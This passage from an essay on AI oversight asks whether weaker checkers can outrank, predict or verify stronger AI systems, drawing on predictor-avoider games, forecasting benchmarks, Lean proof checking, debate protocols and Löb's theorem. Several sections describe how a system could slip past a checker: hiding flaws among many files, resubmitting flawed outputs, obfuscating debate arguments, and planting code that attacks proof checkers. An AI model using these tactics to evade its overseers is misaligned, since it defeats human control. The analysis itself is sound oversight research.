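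*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, shows that the argument has a hidden premise that both sides can finish their calculations, even though the size of each calculation depends on the other. To foresee the avoider's choice, the predictor has to work through the avoider's reasoning, which includes working through the predictor's reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that each side needs at least 10% more computing than the other has. They can't both have enough. The prediction succeeds if only the predictor can finish, but a predictor that can't finish has to guess.

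Scriven's conclusion requires that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their computations against each other, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think this possible. Giving the avoider unlimited computing doesn't help, because an equally unlimited predictor would then be possible too, and each might wait for the other forever. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some possible avoider it can't predict, but they reject the stronger claim that there could be a single avoider that no predictor could predict. Their reply seems right, and it puts the dispute in the same form as Legg's results, where every predictor fails on some sequence but no computable sequence makes every predictor fail.

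Much more powerful machines have a similar limit. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers machines with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given ordinary program will ever stop. Such a machine can predict an ordinary machine, but in general can't predict another machine with the same device.

Brand and Dowe turn the contest into an endlessly repeated game of matching pennies. In each round, a pursuer and an evader choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The pursuer wins if the two match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both learn who won before the next round. Each player's strategy is a program that chooses the next bit from the record of past rounds, and a player may pick the program at random.

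If every program has to halt with an answer, neither side has a lasting advantage. Suppose the pursuer knows the evader's lottery. Some finite list of programs covers, say, 99% of the evader's possible picks. The pursuer copies the first program on the list until it loses a round, then copies the second, and so on. If the evader's program is on the list, the pursuer will eventually copy it, or another that makes the same choices from then on, and never lose again. An evader who knows the pursuer's lottery can do the same but play the opposite of each program. Each side can therefore beat almost anything the other commits to, so no pair of strategies is stable.

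The pursuer wins if the players may also use programs that sometimes run forever, with an endless run counting as 0. The pursuer works through a list of all programs in the same way and loses only a finite number of rounds, whatever the evader does. It can match a program that never stops by running it, because its own endless run also counts as 0. The evader can't copy this method because it would have to output 1 whenever the program never stops, and no program can detect that in general.

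This gives the checker's side an advantage in theory, but a real checker couldn't use it. A real checker can't answer by running forever, and the number of rounds it loses, though finite, may be enormous. If the list goes from short programs to long ones, about 10³⁰¹ programs could come before a 1,000-bit evader. The always-halting game is closer to real oversight, and its outcome depends on which side knows more about the other's program.

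One can also rank predictors by the evaders they learn to beat. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) develops a scale that Hibbard proposed in 2011. Each level of the scale allows evaders whose running time grows faster than the level below permits, and a predictor's rank is the highest level at which it learns every evader. For any given level, the paper describes a predictor that reaches it by searching a growing list of programs for one that would have made all the evader's past choices within the level's time limit, then predicting that program's next choice. This search takes more time than running the evader, so here too the predictor beats a reacting opponent by using more computation. The scale has no top, because for any predictor one can build another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more. Alexander and Hibbard also prove that no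 procedure can always tell which of two predictors ranks higher.

Any practical test would have to use a sample of opponents, and the result would depend on the sample. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives the example of lions, which predict zebras' movements well but may do worse with other animals. Similarly, a checker's good record against last year's system is limited evidence of how it will do against that system's successor.

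A predictor can succeed by using information or a skill that the avoider can't reconstruct, but each use may give the secret away. Scriven therefore recommends holding such an advantage back until a lot is at stake. An overseer might hold back a private checker that the system has never encountered in training.

The number of options also matters. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country has enough missile defences to protect one city with a 75% chance of success. If the enemy might attack either of two cities, the defender's overall chance is 37.5%, and with five possible targets it falls to 15%. A system similarly gains from having more places to hide a flaw. The engineer with two files could check one at random and catch the flaw half the time, however well the system predicts the checker. With 100 files, a random check would catch it only 1% of the time.

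### Good predictors that are poor at other things

Language models show how far accuracy of prediction can diverge from general problem-solving. Their basic training is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Shlegeris and colleagues, compares people with models on ordinary web text in two experiments. One measured how often the top guess was right, and the other measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. People did worse on both than even small models such as GPT-2-large, a 2019 model that couldn't reliably do simple arithmetic or keep to an argument for a page.

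Accuracy is averaged over all tokens, which explains much of this. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens, one token determines whether an argument is correct. A model that misses that token but gets half of the others right scores just under 50%. A person who gets that token and 30% of the others right scores about 30%. The model is a much better predictor, even though only the person followed the argument. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the related point that beating people at this task doesn't rule out poor planning, and adds that the models' wider general knowledge may have helped them in the comparison.

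If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a checker that always predicts "safe" will be right 99.99% of the time but miss every dangerous output. Overall accuracy is useful only if the test questions are similar to the ones that matter.

### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting world events is closer to a checker's work than next-token prediction is, because it requires weighing evidence about something that hasn't happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the probabilities that AI systems assign to future events with those from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The public leaderboard adjusts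 the scores for difficulty and converts them to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points and that the trend suggested parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. Those questions often concern one-off events, for which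 past frequencies are less helpful.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasting, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so steadily improving AI systems are being compared with a human score that no longer changes. The criticism is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The latest models and the original superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on estimates of how hard each set of questions was.

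Contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points per question. A panel of checkers could likewise be less accurate if most of its members were weak.

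An AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Together, these results put the best AI systems about level with the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

Oversight mostly requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if someone runs a program or carries out a plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Forecasts about AI have also been unusually poor. In summer 2026, leading human and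 AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. A good forecasting record is therefore especially weak evidence that a checker can judge what a new AI system could do.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If a checker blocks a plan, nobody finds out whether the plan would have done harm, so the checker's record covers only the plans it allowed. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying a similar problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Evaluators could likewise run blocked plans in an isolated copy of the system's environment. That would reveal immediate damage, but not harm that takes months to appear or depends on how people respond.

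### Outpredicting one system

If a checker has a copy of the system, including its inputs and any random numbers it uses, it can predict the system's next output by running the copy first. This is the simplest case of Legg's result that a predictor for a single sequence needs to be only slightly more complex than that sequence. But the checker may still be unable to tell whether the output is safe. In the earlier one-way function example, a copy would produce the same 256 bits as the system, but a checker that looked only at those bits couldn't tell whether they came from a forbidden string. To judge safety, the checker also has to predict the output's consequences.

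An evaluator could defend the claim that a checker predicts a particular system's harmful actions more accurately than a stated alternative, on stated questions, while the system has no access to the checker. If the system later gets a copy of the checker, the evaluator has to test the claim again. No computable checker can outpredict every system of about its own complexity, because one of those systems runs the checker and reverses its guesses.

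## Ranking two systems at a fixed budget

Scriven's contest between a predictor and an avoider depends on which side can finish its calculation. Performance on ordinary tasks also depends on time and computing power. A system's ability is a curve of its performance at each budget, and a test score is one point on that curve. If two systems' curves cross, their ranking reverses as the budget grows past that point. Davey's amateur chess player, who needs hours to understand a better player's move, shows how much extra time can help.

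### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made the budget part of the definition of a good agent. They objected to calling a program rational because it would eventually make the right choice. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move, so in a tournament it would lose every game on the clock. They proposed *bounded optimality* instead. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program its machine can run, which is the program *l* that maximises

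V(*l*, M, E).

Here M is the machine, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the value the agent can expect to achieve, including any loss from being slow. Legg and Hutter's V scores a rule for acting and ignores the computation needed to choose each action, whereas Russell and Subramanian's V scores a program running on a particular machine, so switching to a faster machine can reverse the ranking of two programs.

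One of their examples has three decision rules. Each takes a fixed time and then recommends an action with a known expected value, called its quality. We can think of the rules as three checkers that must judge an output before it takes effect. The table shows what each would achieve on its own.

| Time available | Quick rule (2 seconds, quality 0.2) | Medium rule (5 seconds, quality 0.5) | Slow rule (7 seconds, quality 0.7) |
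|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unknown, anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Every rule ranks first in at least one row. In the last row, the slow rule finishes only 30% of the time, so it ranks below the medium one. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality rule that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of running time reduces the result's value, the best program is the rule with the highest quality after subtracting that reduction.

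They also construct programs that meet a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality, under any time limit. Roughly, such a program may need a machine faster by some constant factor to match the best program for that limit. Such a program would suit a checker that can't know in advance how long it will have.

An overseer can often choose the deadline. A company doesn't have to merge a pull request within seconds, so it can wait for its slowest and best checker to finish. A checker that guards a live conversation or a moving robot has much less time, so the most accurate checker may be too slow to be useful there.

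### Ten tries against one

The number of attempts is part of the budget too. Suppose model A solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time and model B solves it 60% of the time. A's chance of succeeding at least once in n independent tries is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 59% for four tries, 67% for five, and 89% for ten. A therefore needs five tries to beat a single try by B. If B also gets ten tries, it succeeds at least once 99.99% of the time, so which model is better for the money depends on what a try with each one costs.

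Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose A has a 40% chance per try of solving each task in one half of the set and never solves the other half. It still averages 20% on a single try, but ten tries raise that to only about 50%, below B's 60%.

Someone also has to recognise a right answer. Otherwise, the best anyone can do is pick one of A's ten answers at random, and it will be right only 20% of the time. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and A submits answers until the checker accepts one or the ten tries run out. The accepted answer will be right in 69% of such runs. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, that falls to 55%, and B is ahead again. The ranking of A and B therefore depends partly on the checker.

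Repeated attempts can also help a system get past a checker. If each flawed output has an independent 20% chance of getting through, a system that submits ten will get at least one through 89% of the time. A claim that a checker outranks the system it oversees should state how many attempts the system gets.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used its RE-Bench test to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better with a total budget of 2 hours, and the experts did better with 32. AI agents have improved so much since then that this result is no guide to the budget at which experts would overtake current agents. Budgets still affect rankings, however. For example, Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its maximum effort setting.

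The largest budgets now far exceed what most tests allow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. An evaluator who gives one copy of a model an hour is measuring performance at a much smaller budget.

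### Producing an answer and checking one

Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime in turn and succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover such primes from their product in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits.

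A more striking example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he found it in about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

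The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. One checking program accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in 27 minutes 42 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Six weeks is roughly 19,000 times as long as the faster check and 2,200 times as long as the slower one. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because Claude uses far more per minute than a proof checker does, although someone also had to compile 175,187 files.

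No proof checker could have found this proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. The kernel doesn't look for ideas, and it would rank far below Claude, near the bottom, on any measure of general problem-solving. It can still check Claude's work because the proof is written so that each step is easy to test. Most of the effort in this kind of oversight falls on the system, which has to write everything out.

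### What a proof checker leaves out

A proof checker supports only the claim that the statement written in Lean follows from the axioms the proof uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes several ways this can fall short of what people want to know. A file can declare an extra axiom that assumes something it should have proved. The placeholder "sorry" lets a step through without proof, along with everything built on it. Some commands hand part of the checking to Lean's compiler, so people have to trust more code. The Lean statement may also differ from the conjecture in the title, and only a person can compare the two. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* covers even simpler mistakes, such as a project that doesn't compile or a proof that Lean isn't checking at all.

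Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, looked for these problems in the Riemann proof. ENTER.CO reports that the proof's five central theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also confirmed that the proof concerns the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and tested whether the proof could be used to prove other statements with the same mathematical meaning.

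The checker might also have a bug, or the proof file might contain code that attacks it. The verifiers used several independently developed checkers because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. According to Mint, two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the source files. Safety checkers need the same protection, because the system they are checking may have written everything they read.

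Certifying a proof doesn't require anyone to understand it. Alpöge admits to not yet understanding all the arguments, as Techno-Science reports, and the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human does. Mathematicians can rely on the result anyway because the statement is precise.

Some safety questions are equally precise. Programmers can state in Lean that a program never writes outside its own memory, and a checker can verify a proof of it. But nobody knows how to state in Lean that a business plan is harmless. For questions like that, a weak checker needs some other way to get help from strong systems it doesn't trust.

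### Weak verifiers and strong provers

Complexity theorists, who study how much computing different problems require, have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may give false answers.

Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover that can see the colours will always know, while one that is bluffing has to guess and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the person can be almost certain that the balls differ. This test works only if the prover can't see the coin, but in general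 the verifier (here, the colour-blind person) can toss its coins openly, as long as the prover can't predict them.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a polynomial-time verifier with random coin tosses can check a prover's answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a board of any size. The verifier's work stays manageable, but an honest prover may need an enormous amount of computing.

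Debate adds a second strong system to argue against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei formalised the idea in 2018, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues recount in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The two systems break a problem into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the part they still disagree about.

For example, suppose debater A claims that a computation of a trillion steps gives the answer "safe", and debater B disagrees. A states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If B accepts that statement, their dispute is about the second half. Otherwise it is about the first half. They then split that half in the same way. After 40 rounds, the judge has only one step to check, but an honest debater has to know the correct contents of the memory at every point in dispute. The 2018 theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited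 computing power, and under that assumption debate can also solve every problem in PSPACE.

The same narrowing could work for code. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an argument about a large pull request comes down to which version of a library is running in production. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

#### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, in which a debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can tell which one is false.

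Suppose N is the product of two 300-digit primes and A claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but B would have to factor N to know which. If B picks a range at random, A divides it into ten again, and this continues for about 300 rounds. B's chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁰, so B almost certainly loses despite knowing that A is wrong.

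In this case the judge could run the fast test. The danger is in questions where the judge has no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so the worry isn't only theoretical.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, avoids the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. A debater writes out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, and the opponent points to a faulty step. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. The drawback is that the argument is long. For a pull request, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A system that relies on patterns it learned in training may be unable to write such an argument even when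 its answer is right.

#### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer method, *prover-estimator debate*, returns to splitting a claim into subclaims but gives the opponent, called the estimator, an easier job. The prover splits its claim, and the estimator only has to give each subclaim a probability rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. It earns a reward for identifying the direction of an error, with larger rewards for larger errors. A person judges the last subclaim directly.

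In the factoring example, the estimator can state that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely. It therefore gives each of the prover's ten claims a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim that N is prime no chance. These probabilities are consistent. The prover can't pick out the false claim either, so it will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

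An honest prover can lose under these rules if its argument is fragile. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps to be right, and each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong up to 50% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which means that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some fixed number ρ. In the ten-step argument, ρ is 10. If a conclusion rests on a majority of three pieces of evidence and all three are sound, ρ is only 1.5, because at least two have to fail together to overturn it. An earlier version of the paper got this definition wrong, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of its authors later fixed.

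Instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. An honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover with an unstable argument, but an honest prover that has only an unstable argument will lose too. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for the rest.

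Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With *d* rounds, a developer needs roughly ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. For ten rounds with three subclaims each, that is about 58 debates if ρ is 1.5. In the older method, an opponent that picked subclaims at random would catch the flaw about once in 3¹⁰, or 59,000, debates.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The theorem's limit on the estimator's size contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims but about 11 billion for ten, so the number of subclaims in each round has to be small. The size also grows with the length of the question, the number of rounds and the precision required.

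The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator instead. The proof also fixes the prover first and then fits the estimator to it, so an estimator that works against one system may not work against its successor. The guarantee is about average rewards, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question.

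### What budget a checker needs

The methods divide the work between the judge and the AI systems in different ways.

| Method | What the judge or verifier needs | What the AI systems need | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Time to check every step | Enough computing to find the proof and write it out | Someone has stated the claim correctly |
| Interactive proof | Polynomial time and coin tosses that the prover can't predict | Possibly unlimited computing for the prover | The question has an exact mathematical form |
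| Debate (2018) | Polynomial time | Unlimited computing for both debaters | Both debaters play as well as possible |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Time to check the disputed part | Polynomial time for an honest debater | The debater can write out the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | One direct judgement at the end | More computing for the estimator than for the prover | The argument is stable, and an honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims |

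In all of these methods the judge can be far weaker than the system, but in the debates another strong AI does much of the checking. In prover-estimator debate, the judge has a much smaller computing budget than the system, while the estimator has a larger budget than the system. Whether the checker outranks the system on computing power therefore depends on whether "the checker" includes the estimator.

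A checker that works alone has no such help. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that some AI models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones, and that in some settings even a filter with more running time than the model can't recognise harmful outputs. They accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, so the result rules out a general guarantee that filters work but doesn't show that they fail on typical models.

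Ball and colleagues also question Bengio's proposal for a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it guards. They ask why people who had such a guardrail would use the untrusted agent at all. One answer is that the guardrail would only estimate probabilities, so it could judge a plan but not carry one out. The objection is stronger for work such as answering scientific questions, where the guardrail could do the job itself.

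### Hardness assumptions after October 2026

Some of these arguments assume that certain problems are hard, and AI refuted a well-known assumption of this kind in October 2026. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every method takes time exponential in *n*, although some methods might be faster than trying every combination. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations by their models on the same day.

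OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), according to Aaronson (2026). For large enough *n*, this is faster than any exponential, but √log *n* grows so slowly that the practical gain may be small. If we ignore constant factors, a problem with 1,000 variables would still take about 10¹⁶⁵ steps. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the version checked in Lean establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the published paper. That bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone relying on the exact running time would need to know which bound Lean checked.

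None of the methods in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theorems about interactive proofs and debate need no hardness assumption. The factoring examples assume that factoring is hard, which is a separate assumption, and the best known general method for factoring takes less than exponential time.

Different results by Ball and colleagues rely on one-way functions, public-key encryption and time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't rule out any of these. Quantum Zeitgeist's *one way functions linked to computational limits and state generation* describes research that links the existence of one-way functions to the hypothesis. Any argument for one-way functions that assumes the hypothesis no longer works, but the functions may still exist.

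A proof that P = NP would do far more damage. It would mean that whenever a computer can check an answer in polynomial time, it can also find one in polynomial time. One-way functions and public-key encryption, in their usual sense, could not exist. The question is still open. In *Another AI Breakthrough*, twyman reports that Ryan Williams of MIT thinks computer scientists should now take the possibility more seriously, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still considers it unlikely. If P = NP and the algorithms for finding answers were fast in practice, checkers would benefit too, because they could search for hidden evidence, such as the forbidden string in the one-way function example, without the system's help.

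## Ranking by what one system can prove about the other

A Lean certificate settles one statement at a time. A checker *endorses* a system if it knows the system's code and knows that everything the system asserts is true. If a checker could do this, it could accept each assertion without examining it. Alexander, who proposed letting environments vote, found that two systems can't endorse each other and used this to build a ranking.

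Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, considers reasoners that only state theorems. They do this forever, without observations, rewards or deadlines. A reasoner *knows* a statement if it would eventually state it. Everything it states is true, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and some computer program could print the same list of statements.

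### Counting past infinity with small programs

The ranking uses *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal it names |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
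| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that keeps adding another "Print" | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

Valid codes are built up from End, and a program is a valid code if everything it prints is one. A valid code names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals named by the programs it prints. No program can print all the valid codes and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a valid code, so it would print itself, and would then have to name an ordinal greater than its own.

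A reasoner's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a valid code. If it knows codes only for 0, 1 and 2, its level is 3. If it knows a code for every finite number and for no other ordinal, its level is ω.

Alexander argues that this counts as intelligence because naming large ordinals takes some invention. Anyone can get from ω to ω + 1 by adding another "Print", but reaching ω × 2 requires noticing that pattern and writing a loop for it, and reaching ω × ω requires a loop that writes such loops. Alexander conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the ones before.

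### Why the endorser ranks higher

Suppose reasoner A endorses reasoner B.

1. A knows B's code, so it can write a program P that prints every program B would ever state to be a valid code.
2. A knows that B states only truths, so it knows that everything P prints is a valid code.
3. A therefore knows that P is a valid code too.
4. P names the smallest ordinal greater than all those B knows codes for, which is B's level.
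5. A's level is greater than any ordinal it knows a code for, so it is greater than B's level.

If B knows codes only for the finite numbers, then P is a code for ω, and A's level is at least ω + 1. A can write P without running B, by pasting B's code into a larger program.

Two reasoners can't endorse each other, since each would have to rank above the other, and a reasoner can't endorse itself. A checker that knows exactly what the system knows is at the same level, so in this idealised setting a copy could never endorse its original. That would rule out endorsement in an arrangement like OpenAI's, where the same model writes and reviews the code.

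A chain of reasoners in which each endorses the next must also end, because no sequence of ordinals can go down forever. The first step down from ω, for example, reaches a finite number, which leaves only finitely many more steps. Alexander points out that the results about endorsement hold even if one doesn't accept that the levels measure intelligence.

The theorem doesn't hold in reverse. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns from a trusted mathematics professor that a certain very large ordinal exists. That knowledge could put the agent far above B even if it had never seen B's code. A higher level doesn't even guarantee that A knows everything B knows. If a company did find a checker with a higher level than its system, it would still need to show that the checker could establish anything about that system.

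Alexander concedes that true intelligence is probably not a total order and compares the levels to IQ scores, which also rank people on one scale. The levels do form a total order, but they measure something narrow, since a reasoner could know codes for enormous ordinals and nothing about software security.

The measure covers only truthful reasoners, which is a more basic difficulty for oversight. A reasoner that called an invalid program a valid code would have no level. The company that runs a system can give the checker all the system's code, including the weights, which satisfies half the definition of endorsement. The other half requires everything the system asserts to be true, and people use a checker because they don't know whether it is.

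### An AI that creates another

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) applies the theorem to an AI that writes another AI. If the creator is truthful, works alone, and knows the new AI's code and that the new AI is truthful, the creator has the higher level. The same holds for an AI that rewrites itself, with the old version as creator. Using random numbers to write the new AI doesn't change this. If the creator knows that the result will be one of ten programs and will be truthful, it must know that all ten are truthful, so all ten rank below it.

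The paper's title refers to a principle in biology that no line of organisms can keep reproducing forever without a second parent. Alexander's version has a similar exception for AIs with two parents. Two AIs could each write half of a third and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither would know the full code, so the theorem wouldn't stop the third from ranking above both. But if one AI had created both parents and could infer the third AI's code and truthfulness from theirs, the third would rank below that AI.

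The 2019 paper used the theorem as evidence against an *intelligence explosion*, in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs. That conclusion seems too strong. Alexander argues that a designer who wants an intelligent AI should make one that believes no mathematical falsehoods, but a designer can aim for this without knowing whether they have achieved it. People who train a neural network have its complete code and still can't prove that everything it asserts is true. The 2020 paper also accepts that the new AI may be faster and better at solving problems than its creator, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explosion in the abilities that most people worry about.

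### Gödel, Löb and trust between equals

The ban on self-endorsement is related to Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In 1931, Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In 1985, William Reinhardt showed that a mechanical reasoner can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Alexander reaches the same conclusion using ordinals instead of the self-referring sentences that Gödel used.

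*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes one proof system as trusting another about a statement φ if it can prove "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 states that a system that trusts itself about φ in this sense can already prove φ.

This follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose a system T trusts itself about φ, and let T* be T with the extra axiom that φ is false. T* can prove that T doesn't prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But T* is inconsistent only if T proves φ, so T* has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

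Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved an action safe, and it is deciding whether to switch on a successor that uses the same rule and proof system. To approve the successor's actions in advance, it would have to prove, for every action, "if my successor proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. In formal logic, the argument "my reasoning is sound, and my successor reasons as I do, so its reasoning is sound too" leads to inconsistency.

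The obstacle also affects theories that don't mention proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

A stronger system can prove that everything a weaker one proves is true. If we add that statement about T to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can vouch for T in this way, but T can't do the same for the enlarged system. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a working example in the proof checker HOL4. Its principle lets a user infer φ from "φ is provable", but it assumes that a *large cardinal* exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. People have to accept that assumption on other grounds, so a checker that endorsed a system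 this way would be only as reliable as its extra axiom.

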